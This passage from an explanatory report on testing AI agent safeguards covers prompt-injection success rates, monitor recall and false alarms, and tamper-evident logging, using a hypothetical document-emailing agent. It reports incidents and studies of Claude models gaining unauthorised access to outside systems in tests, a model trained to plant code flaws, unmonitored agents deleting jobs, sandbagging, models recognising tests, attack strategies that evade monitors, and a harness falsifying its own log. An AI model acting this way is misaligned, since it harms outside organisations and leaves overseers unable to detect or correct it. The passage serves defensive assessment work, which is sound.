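The bound also assumes that the tests are independent and represent the attacks to come. Three hundred rewordings of one file are closer to one test than to 300 independent tests, and attackers choose their files instead of drawing them at random. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) raises a similar objection to figures in AI developers' publications. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, and a Gemini report counted a challenge as a success if the model managed it at least once in 5 to 30 attempts. Neither count can be used as the number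 of independent trials. When a report gives a rate of 0% without the number of trials, there may still have been a success, since one in 300 rounds to 0%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that when harm occurs below a certain rate, a clean result from a fixed number of tests cannot be informative evidence of safety, however the evaluation is designed. If the agent leaked once in 10,000 hostile files, 300 tests would come out clean 97% of the time, so the assessor would expect a clean result even if that rate were too high to tolerate.

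The theorem applies to whatever event the assessor counts, so the assessor can also use a stricter scoring rule that counts every forbidden email the model tries to send, including those the block stops. These attempts are common enough for 300 tests to measure, but their rate is not the leak rate.

### Where the remaining attacks succeed

Li and colleagues ran their protective software on five models in three fields (file systems, finance and telecoms), using 1,050 attacks that had played no part in its development. Without the software, 479 attacks succeeded. With it, 105 did, a reduction of 78%. An assessor might be tempted to enter 0.78 as the effectiveness κ in the residual-risk formula, but the software did much worse than that against some kinds of attack. Of the 105 successes, 54 fell into five of the 25 risk types that the paper displays:

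| Risk type | Attacks | Successes without software | Successes with software | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to files | 90 | 58 | 16 | 72% |
| Using more access or data than the task needs | 50 | 33 | 12 | 64% |
| Acting without consent | 70 | 42 | 9 | 79% |
| Automated decisions without safeguards | 30 | 15 | 8 | 47% |
| Scams aimed at a client | 15 | 9 | 9 | 0% |
| All other types | 795 | 322 | 51 | 84% |

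The small counts make the individual percentages rough. Still, the software made no measurable difference to the client scams, the solicitation of options trades or the financial fraud in telecoms. In all three, the agent carried out a permitted operation, such as emailing the named recipient, and the harm lay in the content. Results also varied by model. In the file-system tests, 44.3% of attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Flash still succeeded, while none on Claude Sonnet 4.6 did.

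The document agent has the same weak point. If a hostile file gets it to send one client's contract to another client, the block lets the message through because the recipient's address is on the approved list. The assessor has to test and report that route separately, because a clean result for unapproved domains gives no evidence about it.

### What prevention costs

A defence can reduce the attack success rate to zero by stopping the agent from doing anything useful. In Li and colleagues' comparison, an earlier defence called CaMeL stopped every attack in AgentDyn, a benchmark of long tasks across several applications, but the agent completed none of the legitimate tasks. With no defence, the agent completed 73.3% of them and 12.8% of attacks succeeded. Li and colleagues' own software also stopped every attack, and the agent completed 75% of the legitimate tasks. They adapted the rival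 defences themselves and kept each one fixed across all models, so a specialist might have got better results from CaMeL.

Commercial safeguards have milder drawbacks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) explained that Fable 5's safeguards passed queries on some topics to a less capable model. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. That figure presumably includes some sessions in which the safeguards were right to trigger, so it is not a false-alarm rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but says that the classifiers will continue to block some harmless or borderline uses.

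At the hypothetical firm, somebody has to add each new client's domain to the list before the agent can write to that client. If that takes two days, staff may start sending documents from their own accounts, or press for broad exceptions that weaken the block. An assessor should therefore measure how much legitimate work the agent completes under the same settings used in the attack tests.

### Whether better prevention would be enough

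A hard limit often deserves money before a monitor, because a leak can't be undone once a stranger has read the document. If the agent could not send email at all, nobody would need to scan its outgoing mail. But the firm bought the agent partly to send email, so some route has to stay open, and the firm should not spend its whole budget on prevention.

On an open route, the firm depends on training and filters, and strong versions of either are rare in the research that Truong-Le and colleagues reviewed. The lowest success rate in Gray Swan's November contest was 0.3% per attempt. Even at that rate, 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success.

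Preventive controls can also fail without anyone noticing. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. Anthropic could find these incidents because it had kept the transcripts.

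## Testing detective controls: what they catch and what they miss

Anthropic found those three incidents only by searching old transcripts. It says its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, left out a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. When they scanned it, they found one more incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

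A detective control flags an email without stopping it, so that people can act afterwards. The engineer on call can't cut off an agent that nobody suspects, and a fault that leaks one document a month will continue until somebody notices. Alarms also show how well prevention works in real use, which can differ from the results of pre-release tests. In April 2026, Anthropic described a model that its researchers had trained to put flaws into code only under certain conditions. The pre-release audit missed the problem, but Anthropic's monitoring detected the harmful behaviour.

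### Recall, false alarms and precision

Suppose the document agent sends 100,000 emails a year, and 20 of them take a confidential document to someone who should not have it. These 20 got past the domain block, perhaps because the recipient was another client. The monitor flags attachments that match confidential documents, so it will also flag some harmless emails, such as those that send a client its own papers. Three figures describe its performance:

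- Recall is the share of harmful emails that the monitor flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless emails that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged emails that are harmful.

With a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the year looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 98,980 | 99,980 |
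| Total | about 1,016 | about 98,984 | 100,000 |

Precision is 16 ÷ 1,016, or about 1.6%. It is so low because only one email in 5,000 is harmful (the base rate), so the 1% of harmless emails wrongly flagged far outnumber the 80% of the 20 harmful emails that are caught. Perfect recall would raise precision only to about 2%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 14%.

This monitor classifies about 98,996 of the 100,000 emails correctly, so a vendor could truthfully call it 99% accurate, but a monitor that never flagged anything would be 99.98% accurate.

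The firm's reviewers would see about 20 alarms a week, with a real one roughly every three weeks. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take about 250 hours a year, which the firm can probably staff. The greater danger is that reviewers stop checking alarms carefully, because someone who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 98% of the time.

If the firm knows the monitor's recall, it can use the alarms to estimate how often prevention fails. At 80% recall, 16 confirmed leaks suggest about 20 in total (16 ÷ 0.8). If recall were only 40%, the total would be about 40, and the domain block would be letting through twice as many leaks as the firm believed.

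### What a second-stage review must achieve

The firm could put a slower, more careful check between the monitor and its reviewers, though any true alarm the check discarded would become a miss. If the check kept all 16 true alarms, it would have to discard about 98.4% of the false ones for half of the remaining alarms to be true.

Anthropic's internal monitoring has such a stage. In the April assessment, Anthropic reported that the stage filtered out 95% of the initial flags and, in a small test, forwarded four of five planted transcripts. The same performance at the firm would reduce 1,016 alarms to about 51, about 13 of them real. Precision would rise to 25%, but recall across the two stages would fall from 80% to 64%. Because the test used only five transcripts, its result is compatible with a true forwarding rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

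A filter designed to catch one kind of harm can miss others. Anthropic's monitor flagged two incidents in which Claude Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the second stage did not pass them on. Anthropic thinks this was probably because that stage focused on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour.

The assessor therefore needs a figure for the whole process:

overall recall = coverage × monitor's recall × share the second stage keeps × share reviewers recognise

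Coverage is the share of harmful activity that the monitor examines. If the firm scans every email, the first stage flags 80% of the harmful ones, the second stage keeps 80% of those true alarms, and reviewers recognise 90% of the ones that remain, overall recall is 1.0 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 58%. Each rate must be measured on the cases that passed the previous step, as in the auditor's chain of checks.

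### What to monitor, and when

Scanning a random quarter of the agent's emails would save money, but the monitor would flag only about 4 of the 20 harmful ones. Precision would stay at 1.6%, so reviewers would see nothing unusual in the alarms. With a sample of 0.2%, the monitor would catch a harmful email about once every 31 years. Sampling works much better for frequent faults. If a bad update made the agent misdirect 2,000 emails, even the 0.2% sample would have about a 96% chance of producing a true alarm.

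The firm can scan messages before or after they leave. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found in simulated deployments that a weaker monitor checking actions before they took effect provided more safety than its best monitor checking afterwards. If the firm held back flagged messages, about 1,000 harmless emails a year would wait for a reviewer. Scanning afterwards doesn't delay any emails, but the alarm may come too late for a response to help.

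Some harm is visible only across many actions. Emailing one client's contract can look ordinary, but sending 40 different clients' contracts to the same address in a week is suspicious. A commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes Anthropic's move towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly for this reason. Anthropic had caught several attacks that used compromised customer accounts only by looking across many requests. To test this kind of detection, an assessor has to plant whole sequences of emails and count each sequence as one case.

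### Estimating recall with planted cases

Reviewers can measure precision by checking the flagged emails. Recall is harder to measure because it also depends on the harmful emails the control missed. Random sampling is hardly practical when only 4 in about 98,984 unflagged emails are harmful, because a reviewer would have to read nearly 25,000 to expect to find one.

Assessors therefore plant test cases. At the firm, the assessor could have the agent send 100 emails with marked confidential documents to mailboxes the firm controls, without warning the reviewers. If the monitor flags 80, its estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 87%. The assessor can also estimate overall recall by following the same emails through the second stage and on to the reviewers.

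That interval allows for chance but not for the possibility that real leaks differ from the planted ones. A monitor that matches attachments catches complete, unaltered documents most easily. If the assessor plants only those, the estimate is little evidence of how often the monitor would catch leaks of edited documents or extracts.

In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how researchers generated the artificial records of harmful agent activity used to test it. For the document agent, that range would be from one missed harmful email in 25 years to four or five every year. AISI regards showing that artificial attacks represent real ones as an unsolved problem.

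Another approach is to compare the monitor with a different detector. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique in which Claude assesses each conversation immediately after responding, giving the type of possible harm and a priority for human review. On Claude Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures are close to those in the document agent example, but the 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it leaves out harmful conversations that both miss. The comparison can also understate the new technique's accuracy, because any harmful conversation that it catches and the stronger classifier misses would count as a false alarm. The technique has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's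 other methods had not identified.

Human judgement is also an imperfect standard for testing monitors. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, discusses OpenAI's report that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. If employees notice only obvious misbehaviour, this result is little evidence that the monitor catches subtler misbehaviour.

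### Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an appendix on how the company monitors its internal use of AI. Most of this monitoring happens offline, meaning that other models read records of what an agent did after it has acted. One monitor reads only the model's output, including its written reasoning, and another reads the prompts as well. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives their coverage:

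| Internal activity | Material read | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls with significant effects from common coding agents | Prompts and output | 25% |
| Other internal programming-interface traffic with signs of tool use | Prompts and output | 0.2% |
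| All other traffic | Prompts and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

About half of the text from agent software at some point reaches the monitor that reads prompts. After the second stage, researchers review about 50 records of agent activity a week by hand. Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring did not cover all use of agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that by 31 August the company had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents.

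Coverage gives no indication of how many harmful actions the monitors recognise. Anthropic's April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview includes detection rates for an earlier version of the system, which used Claude Opus 4.6 for both monitors. The monitor that reads prompts has since moved to Opus 4.8, so these rates are not results for the August system. Anthropic tested that monitor with artificial transcripts, public benchmarks, records of real misbehaviour and attacks by a METR staff member, who spent three weeks looking for weaknesses. It compared a version that gave its verdict directly with one that reasoned in writing first:

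| Test material | Flagged, direct verdict | Flagged, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Agents with extended reasoning attempting a hidden side task in the SHADE-Arena benchmark | 94% | 97% |
| Internal transcripts selected for recklessness or security risk | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| METR's attack strategies that mostly failed to get past the monitor | 5 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 |
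| METR's most successful strategy | about 0% | about 0% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

Reasoning before deciding whether to flag improved detection on most of the tests but roughly tripled the flags on ordinary traffic. Nearly all of that traffic is presumably harmless, so its flag rate approximates the false-positive rate. The monitor that reads only output flagged 72% of artificial reasoning passages and 1.2% of ordinary traffic.

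Averaging these tests would hide the strategy that the monitor almost never caught. Anthropic judged that recall was probably high for most misalignment risks from coding agents, except strategic sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. But it had not tested the complete process on transcripts designed to defeat it, and it regularly changed the second-stage filters without measuring the effect on recall. In April, the monitoring also left out reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and most evaluations.

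GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot judge how effective Anthropic's or OpenAI's offline monitoring is overall from what the companies publish. It recommends that they report coverage for each type of deployment, the share of artificial attacks that reach reviewers, the share that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. Outside reviewers may have little more information than the companies publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, so it does not independently measure recall.

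monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and check a monitor's coverage, its ability to detect misbehaviour and its trustworthiness as separate claims. Trustworthiness matters because developers often build monitors from their own models, which might overlook misbehaviour by a similar model. Anthropic looked for this in a few small experiments before April and saw nothing concerning, but it described the scenarios as probably not very realistic.

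### When models recognise a test

The August *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. Tests at AISI give some reason for concern. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models, and in ten runs a model took action against real targets on the internet. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that in later replays, newer Claude models attacked less and more often said they were in a test. They may have attacked less because they were safer, because they recognised the test, or both.

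This matters for recall because researchers often produce planted cases by placing a model in situations where it might misbehave. A model that detects the test may refuse, or may misbehave more openly than it would during real work. If the monitor is also a model, it may flag a planted case partly because it looks artificial. Suppose half of the firm's planted emails look artificial, and the monitor flags 95% of those but only 65% of the realistic ones. Measured recall would be 80%, but the monitor would catch only 13 of the 20 real leaks. An assessor can check for this effect by having people or another model identify the artificial-looking cases and recalculating recall without them.

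In April, Anthropic judged there was a low risk that the model's ability to recognise tests would undermine its alignment assessment, mainly because Anthropic had also observed the model in real internal use. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is less reassured and argues that the problem is greater if a model is dangerous. Real use helps only if someone monitors it and can recognise problematic behaviour.

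### When a monitor raises no alarms

Suppose the document agent's monitor produces no true alarms for a year. If each leak has the same independent chance of detection, the 95% upper confidence limit on the average number of leaks a year is about 3 ÷ recall. That is just under 4 at 80% recall, but 30 at 10% recall, which is more than the firm's original 20. If nobody has measured recall, the firm can't use the lack of alarms to set a useful limit.

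Recall can also fall to zero without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap from May 2025 to April 2026, when classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations with Claude. The setting that switched them off also stopped the system from recording flags, so the absence of flags was no evidence that the contractors had behaved well. Anthropic later ran another classifier over the transcripts it had kept, which flagged 62 transcripts, excluding authorised attack tests. Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. This is better evidence than the absence of flags, though its strength depends on the second classifier's recall.

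In another case from the August report, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, which were also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned of the deletion because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

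## Checking evidentiary controls: can the records settle what happened?

A log of the unmonitored agents' activity on Anthropic's cluster would have shown which commands they ran. Whether it could settle what happened would have depended on what it captured and who could have changed it. An assessor tests an evidentiary control by giving the records to someone who was not there and asking them a specific question. For the document agent, the question might be which file caused it to send a client's contract to a stranger, or whether it sent anything else.

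### Debugging logs and evidence

Most software keeps logs so that engineers can find faults. The engineers trust the log because it comes from their own system, and they can run the program again if something is missing. A client whose contract has leaked has no such reason to trust the firm's log and cannot rerun the event. The log is evidence for the client only if it can be verified without relying on the firm's word, so the assessor has to ask who wrote it, who could have changed it afterwards, and which question it can be used to answer.

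*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes recording an action from recording enough to reconstruct it. If the document agent's log shows that it called the mail tool at 15:40 but omits the recipient, nobody can check whether the message went to an approved domain. Logging more calls in the same format would not help. Context matters too, because an email that a person approved looks different if the log also shows that a policy check had blocked an earlier version and the agent had reworded it.

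The question of who wrote the log is harder for AI agents than for most office systems. The software that runs an agent, called a harness, passes messages between the model and its tools and usually writes the only record of the run. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

### Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints

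Firms often describe their logs as tamper-proof, which usually means that the logs use one or more of three techniques.

A hash function turns any text or file into a short string, and changing one character of the input produces a different string. In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose entry 1 records that the document agent opened a tender, entry 2 that it looked up the merger terms, and entry 3 that it emailed them. If someone later edits entry 2, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 3. But a person who controls the whole log can edit entry 2 and recalculate every hash after it, which makes the chain valid again. Deleting the last few entries also leaves a valid chain.

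A digital signature can reveal tampering by intruders. The log's writer signs the entries with a secret key, and anyone can check them with the matching public key. A keyed hash works similarly, but the checker also needs the secret key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports 500 attempts to tamper with a log protected by keyed hashes, using five methods such as editing, deleting and reordering entries. The check detected all 500, but the attackers did not have the key. A firm that holds its own key can rewrite its log and sign it again.

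An outside checkpoint makes that harder. The firm periodically gives the latest hash to somebody it does not control, so a log rewritten later will no longer match. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that publishes checkpoints on a public blockchain. The system groups log entries into batches and combines the hashes in each batch, pair by pair, into a single hash (a structure called a Merkle tree). The firm can then prove that one entry belongs to a batch of 100 by disclosing about seven hashes and none of the other entries. The system adds about 48 microseconds per event, and checkpoints for 100,000 events cost $2.30. If the document agent produced three log entries for each of its 100,000 emails a year, checkpoints would cost the firm about $7 a year.

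| What happens to the log | Hash chain alone | With a signature | With an outside checkpoint as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits an entry and leaves the later hashes alone | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| An intruder without the key rebuilds the chain | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| The firm rewrites the log and signs it again | Missed | Missed | Detected for entries before the last checkpoint |
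| The software never writes the entry | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The last row concerns the difference between integrity and completeness. Integrity means that nobody altered the recorded entries, and completeness means that the log includes every relevant event. All three techniques work only on entries that exist. If the harness sends an email without logging it, the chain links the previous entry directly to the next one. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly list completeness as a non-goal of their system.

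### A log that verifies and is false

Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding agent, and then made aider falsify that record. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check because the software had calculated the hashes over the false entries.

The researchers also kept a second log outside the harness, in which a separate process recorded every message between the harness and the model, every program that started and every file that changed. Comparing the two logs exposed all 28 falsehoods. Events that appeared only in the outside log had been omitted from the harness's log, and events that appeared only in the harness's log had been invented.

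*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites this result, under the preprint's earlier title, as 0 of 28 against 28 of 28. Those figures come from the easiest of several tests, because the researchers knew what they had falsified. In a harder test, they applied the comparison to one unfamiliar record at a time. It found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records until the researchers widened its list of exceptions. They then fixed all the rules in advance and ran the agents on a third company's model. In that test, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

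Records can also be incomplete when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, rejects any reply that contains several tool calls at once and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Faults of this kind affected 19 of its 28 runs on the third company's model, and each record looked complete. Careful reading doesn't reliably expose faulty records. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of unaltered ones. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10% respectively.

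The harness might bypass a second, outside log, and the log's operator could rewrite it. Dai and colleagues addressed the risk of rewriting by retrieving the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs. These copies matched the outside log exactly.

### Making a claim checkable

Zhao begins with what firms claim about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email". Before anyone looks at the records, a checkable claim has to specify:

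- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period it covers
- the records needed to check it, who writes each one, and that the auditor can obtain them
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one genuine action within its scope broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

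A single unapproved email contradicts a claim that every email was approved, whereas an auditor who can tolerate a 5% rate of lapses may accept some exceptions. A firm that expects a few lapses in 100,000 emails would do better to claim a maximum lapse rate and set a decision rule to match.

Zhao uses the example of an invented firm whose document agent reads a folder, summarises it and emails documents. Zhao created the records for teaching and did not run an agent. The firm's policy, P-7, requires a signed-in person to approve each external email with an attachment before it is sent. A separate authorisation server then issues a permission, called a grant, that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash. The checkable version of the firm's claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of P-7. This is narrower than the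 original claim because it excludes emails without attachments and allows a person to approve a batch of documents for one recipient.

Three systems write the records. The agent logs its own actions, the authorisation server logs grants, and the mail gateway logs deliveries. Zhao then considers five states of the evidence:

| State | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and lets it email any domain | The March claim is undecidable, because a configuration does not show what the agent sent |
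| B | For one email, all three logs agree. The server recorded the approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway recorded the delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and attachment | This email met the policy. The March claim still depends on the others |
| C | A user clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window and the gateway delivered the email, but the server's log contains no grant for it | The email broke the policy, so the March claim is contradicted if the server's log is complete |
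| D | The agent's log names no grant for an email, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage | This email is undecidable. The lost log is a separate finding about record-keeping |
| E | The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account | The fourth email is undecidable, because a person may have used the same account |

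In State C, somebody apparently approved the email. But the only record of the approval comes from the agent's own interface, and a click there isn't the kind of approval P-7 requires. Zhao uses a draft internet standard under which such confirmations likewise "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

### Why support needs more than contradiction

Zhao proves in a short lemma that no reliable rule can decide a claim from the records if two possible histories would leave exactly the same records and the claim is true in one and false in the other. The rule would have to give the same answer in both cases, so it would be wrong in one of them.

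In one possible history, the agent sent two approved emails in March and logged both. In another, it also sent a third email without approval and did not log it. The agent's log is identical in both histories, so an auditor with only that log cannot support the claim that the agent sent no unapproved emails that month, however well the log is signed.

The coverage condition requires that some record would reveal any action the agent left out. A mail gateway can provide such a record if every external email must pass through it. The authorisation condition requires independent records showing that a person approved the details that matter, here the recipient and the attachment. The completeness condition must be checked separately from integrity, because an unlogged email changes neither the signed entries nor the checkpoints. Zhao proves that, under the proofs' assumptions, a claim cannot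 be supported unless these conditions are met, but meeting them does not guarantee support.

Contradicting a claim takes less evidence than confirming it. For example, one genuine email and a complete log of grants that contains no grant for that email are enough, even if many other records are missing.

The proofs assume that the agent and the team running it may leave actions out of their log but never invent any. The 14 made-up sentences that Dai and colleagues report show that software can do both. The assumption matters in State C, where the gateway shows that the email left, but only the agent's own log shows that the agent sent it. If that entry could be false, State C would have the same problem as State E.

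The other records in Zhao's example come from systems run by different teams within the same firm. That independence may satisfy the firm's own auditors, but a client in a dispute with the firm would have reason to ask for an outside record, such as the one kept by the recipient's mail provider.

### Testing the document agent's log

The document agent cannot alter its log, but the assessor still has to find out whether the log is complete. The firm's mail server keeps its own list of deliveries, so the assessor can compare the two records for a whole year. Emails on the server but not in the log point to gaps in logging or to someone else using the account. Log entries with no matching delivery may be fabricated, or may record messages that the domain block stopped.

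Matching every email is much better than sampling here. If the assessor looked up the 100 emails planted to test the monitor and found them all in the log, up to about 3% of all entries could still be missing. That would be 3,000 emails a year, enough to include all 20 harmful ones.

The comparison covers only email. If the agent opened a file without logging it, the mail server would have no trace of that, so the assessor also needs a second record of file access, such as the document store's own log. A useful further test is to give the records to someone outside the team and time how long they take to trace one planted email back to the file that caused it. Zhao suggests testing the method in a similar way, by planting known violations, deleting records and re-signing the shortened log, but has not done so.

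### One finance firm's case records

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that check the identity of people applying for consumer credit. US law requires a lender that refuses credit to give reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered. The lender must therefore be able to reconstruct each decision, whether or not anyone attacked the system.

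In the design that Guda and colleagues set out, every event in an application carries the same case number. The events form a chain of tool calls, policy look-ups, removals of personal data, model calls and a final decision, and each has a sequence number. Before the system stores a decision, a program called the reconstruction gate tries to rebuild its basis from the case number alone:

1. It collects the case's events, and the case fails if there are none, if any are malformed or if a sequence number is missing.
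2. It looks for the policy the agent applied, and marks the case incomplete if there is none.
3. It checks every model call, and the case fails if one contained personal data or has no record that the data was removed.
4. It checks that there is a decision and at least one tool call, and that the events link up.
5. It checks the remaining rules, including whether the agent used only the tools it was allowed to use.

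If any step fails, a person reviews the case. The gate is preventive as well as evidentiary, because it holds back decisions that nobody could later explain.

Guda and colleagues prove that the gate passes a case exactly when it meets all their rules, if five assumptions hold. Every tool call and model call must go through the controlled path. The log must include every field the rules need, and it must be impossible to alter. The components that judge permissions, policy status and personal data must be correct, and the software that removes personal data must run in the permitted jurisdiction. They regard a tool call that bypasses the controlled path as the main practical danger. The system assigns a sequence number only when it writes an event, so a call that it never logs leaves no gap in the numbers, which is another form of Zhao's lemma.

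The firm's internal auditors, not its security testers, found the most consequential failures. The compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores, but the agent couldn't use the new policy until a person signed it off, so it kept demanding the check from these applicants. The gate would probably have passed these cases, because the old policy was still marked as approved. Guda and colleagues propose sending cases to a person whenever a newer policy is waiting for approval. Their paper is inconsistent about the sign-off step, describing it in one place as the cause of the delay and in another as part of the remedy.

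The auditors also found that the logs of tool calls were good enough for debugging but did not include case numbers, so they could not trace a refused application to the look-ups behind it. The firm had to change and retest every tool to fix this. Its auditors could then reconstruct any case.

These findings come from a single deployment whose records are confidential, and the paper does not report how many applicants were affected. The released code runs on synthetic data, so it shows the gate can be built but not how often the five assumptions held in production. Reconstructing a decision perfectly also does not establish that the decision was correct.

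### Speed and lost entries

Keeping good records need not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues describe a tool that intercepts each tool call, decides whether to allow it, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond.

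Heavy use can cause quieter problems. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a log that recorded every step when programs wrote to it one at a time. When several wrote at once, entries disappeared without any error message:

| Programs writing at once | Entries lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Jing fixed the fault by making each program lock the file and confirm that the entry had reached the disk. This reduced the losses to zero, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The software that read the log also silently skipped damaged lines, so nobody would have noticed them without a separate count.

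Searching slowed as the log grew. At 50,000 lines, finding the newest entry took 164 milliseconds and finding the oldest took 676. After Jing changed the search to start from the end of the file, finding the newest took under a millisecond, but finding the oldest still took 228. At three entries per email, the document agent would reach 50,000 lines in two months. An assessor should therefore test the log at the size and traffic the firm expects, with several copies of the agent running.

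### Watermarks and fingerprints

Some records travel with the content. A watermark is a hidden signal that a developer builds into a model or its output, and a fingerprint is a pattern in a model's behaviour that identifies it. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies both under attribution and accountability because they help to prove where an image or a model came from. Neither shows who requested the image or whether that person had permission.

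When logs are missing, hidden signals in text can help an auditor work out which of several agents wrote each passage. The technique Nian and colleagues describe attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly in the main tests. When all the agents' identifiers were removed, correct attribution to individual agents fell to between 21% and 25%, compared with at most about 4% for the alternatives.

Origin matters for the document agent because its log records which model was behind each action. If the firm buys access through a reseller, it may have only the reseller's word for which model that was. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, note that a customer in this position cannot verify which model it is getting without additional mechanisms.

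### Article 12 of the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must make the system's functioning traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to keep the logs for at least six months.

These duties do not apply yet because the AI Omnibus, a regulation of July 2026, postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and education. For high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028, a year later than before, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline 2026 R2* (2026).

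Article 12 may apply to the document agent. Emailing contracts is not an obvious high-risk use, but the agent also summarises CVs, and employment is an Annex III area. If the firm used those summaries to choose whom to interview, it would need legal advice on whether the system was high-risk.

Complying with Article 12 would not necessarily settle a dispute. Zhao notes that the article does not specify which records would decide a particular claim or who should write them. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough where people and AI work together. Many serious failures arise from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody exercised, which such logs may not show.

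### Whether blocking matters more

Stopping any single leak is better than documenting it, so a firm that can afford only a better block or a log should usually buy the block. If the block stopped ten of the 20 harmful emails a year, ten more documents would stay inside the firm, which no log could achieve.

In practice the firm seldom has to choose between blocking and auditing. Nian and colleagues argue that the two do not compete, because software that checks an action before it happens is also in the best position to record it. In their test, checking and recording together took 8.3 milliseconds. A firm that already runs the check needs to do little more to produce the record, although it still has to store and protect it.

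The argument for blocking also assumes that the firm knows what its block lets through. If a harmful email gets out and the firm has no reliable record, it must either warn everyone whose papers the agent could have opened or guess whom to warn. The lender in Guda and colleagues' study would have a similar problem if a hostile document changed a credit decision, because the applicant might already have received a letter giving the wrong reasons for the decision.

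### Privacy and intent

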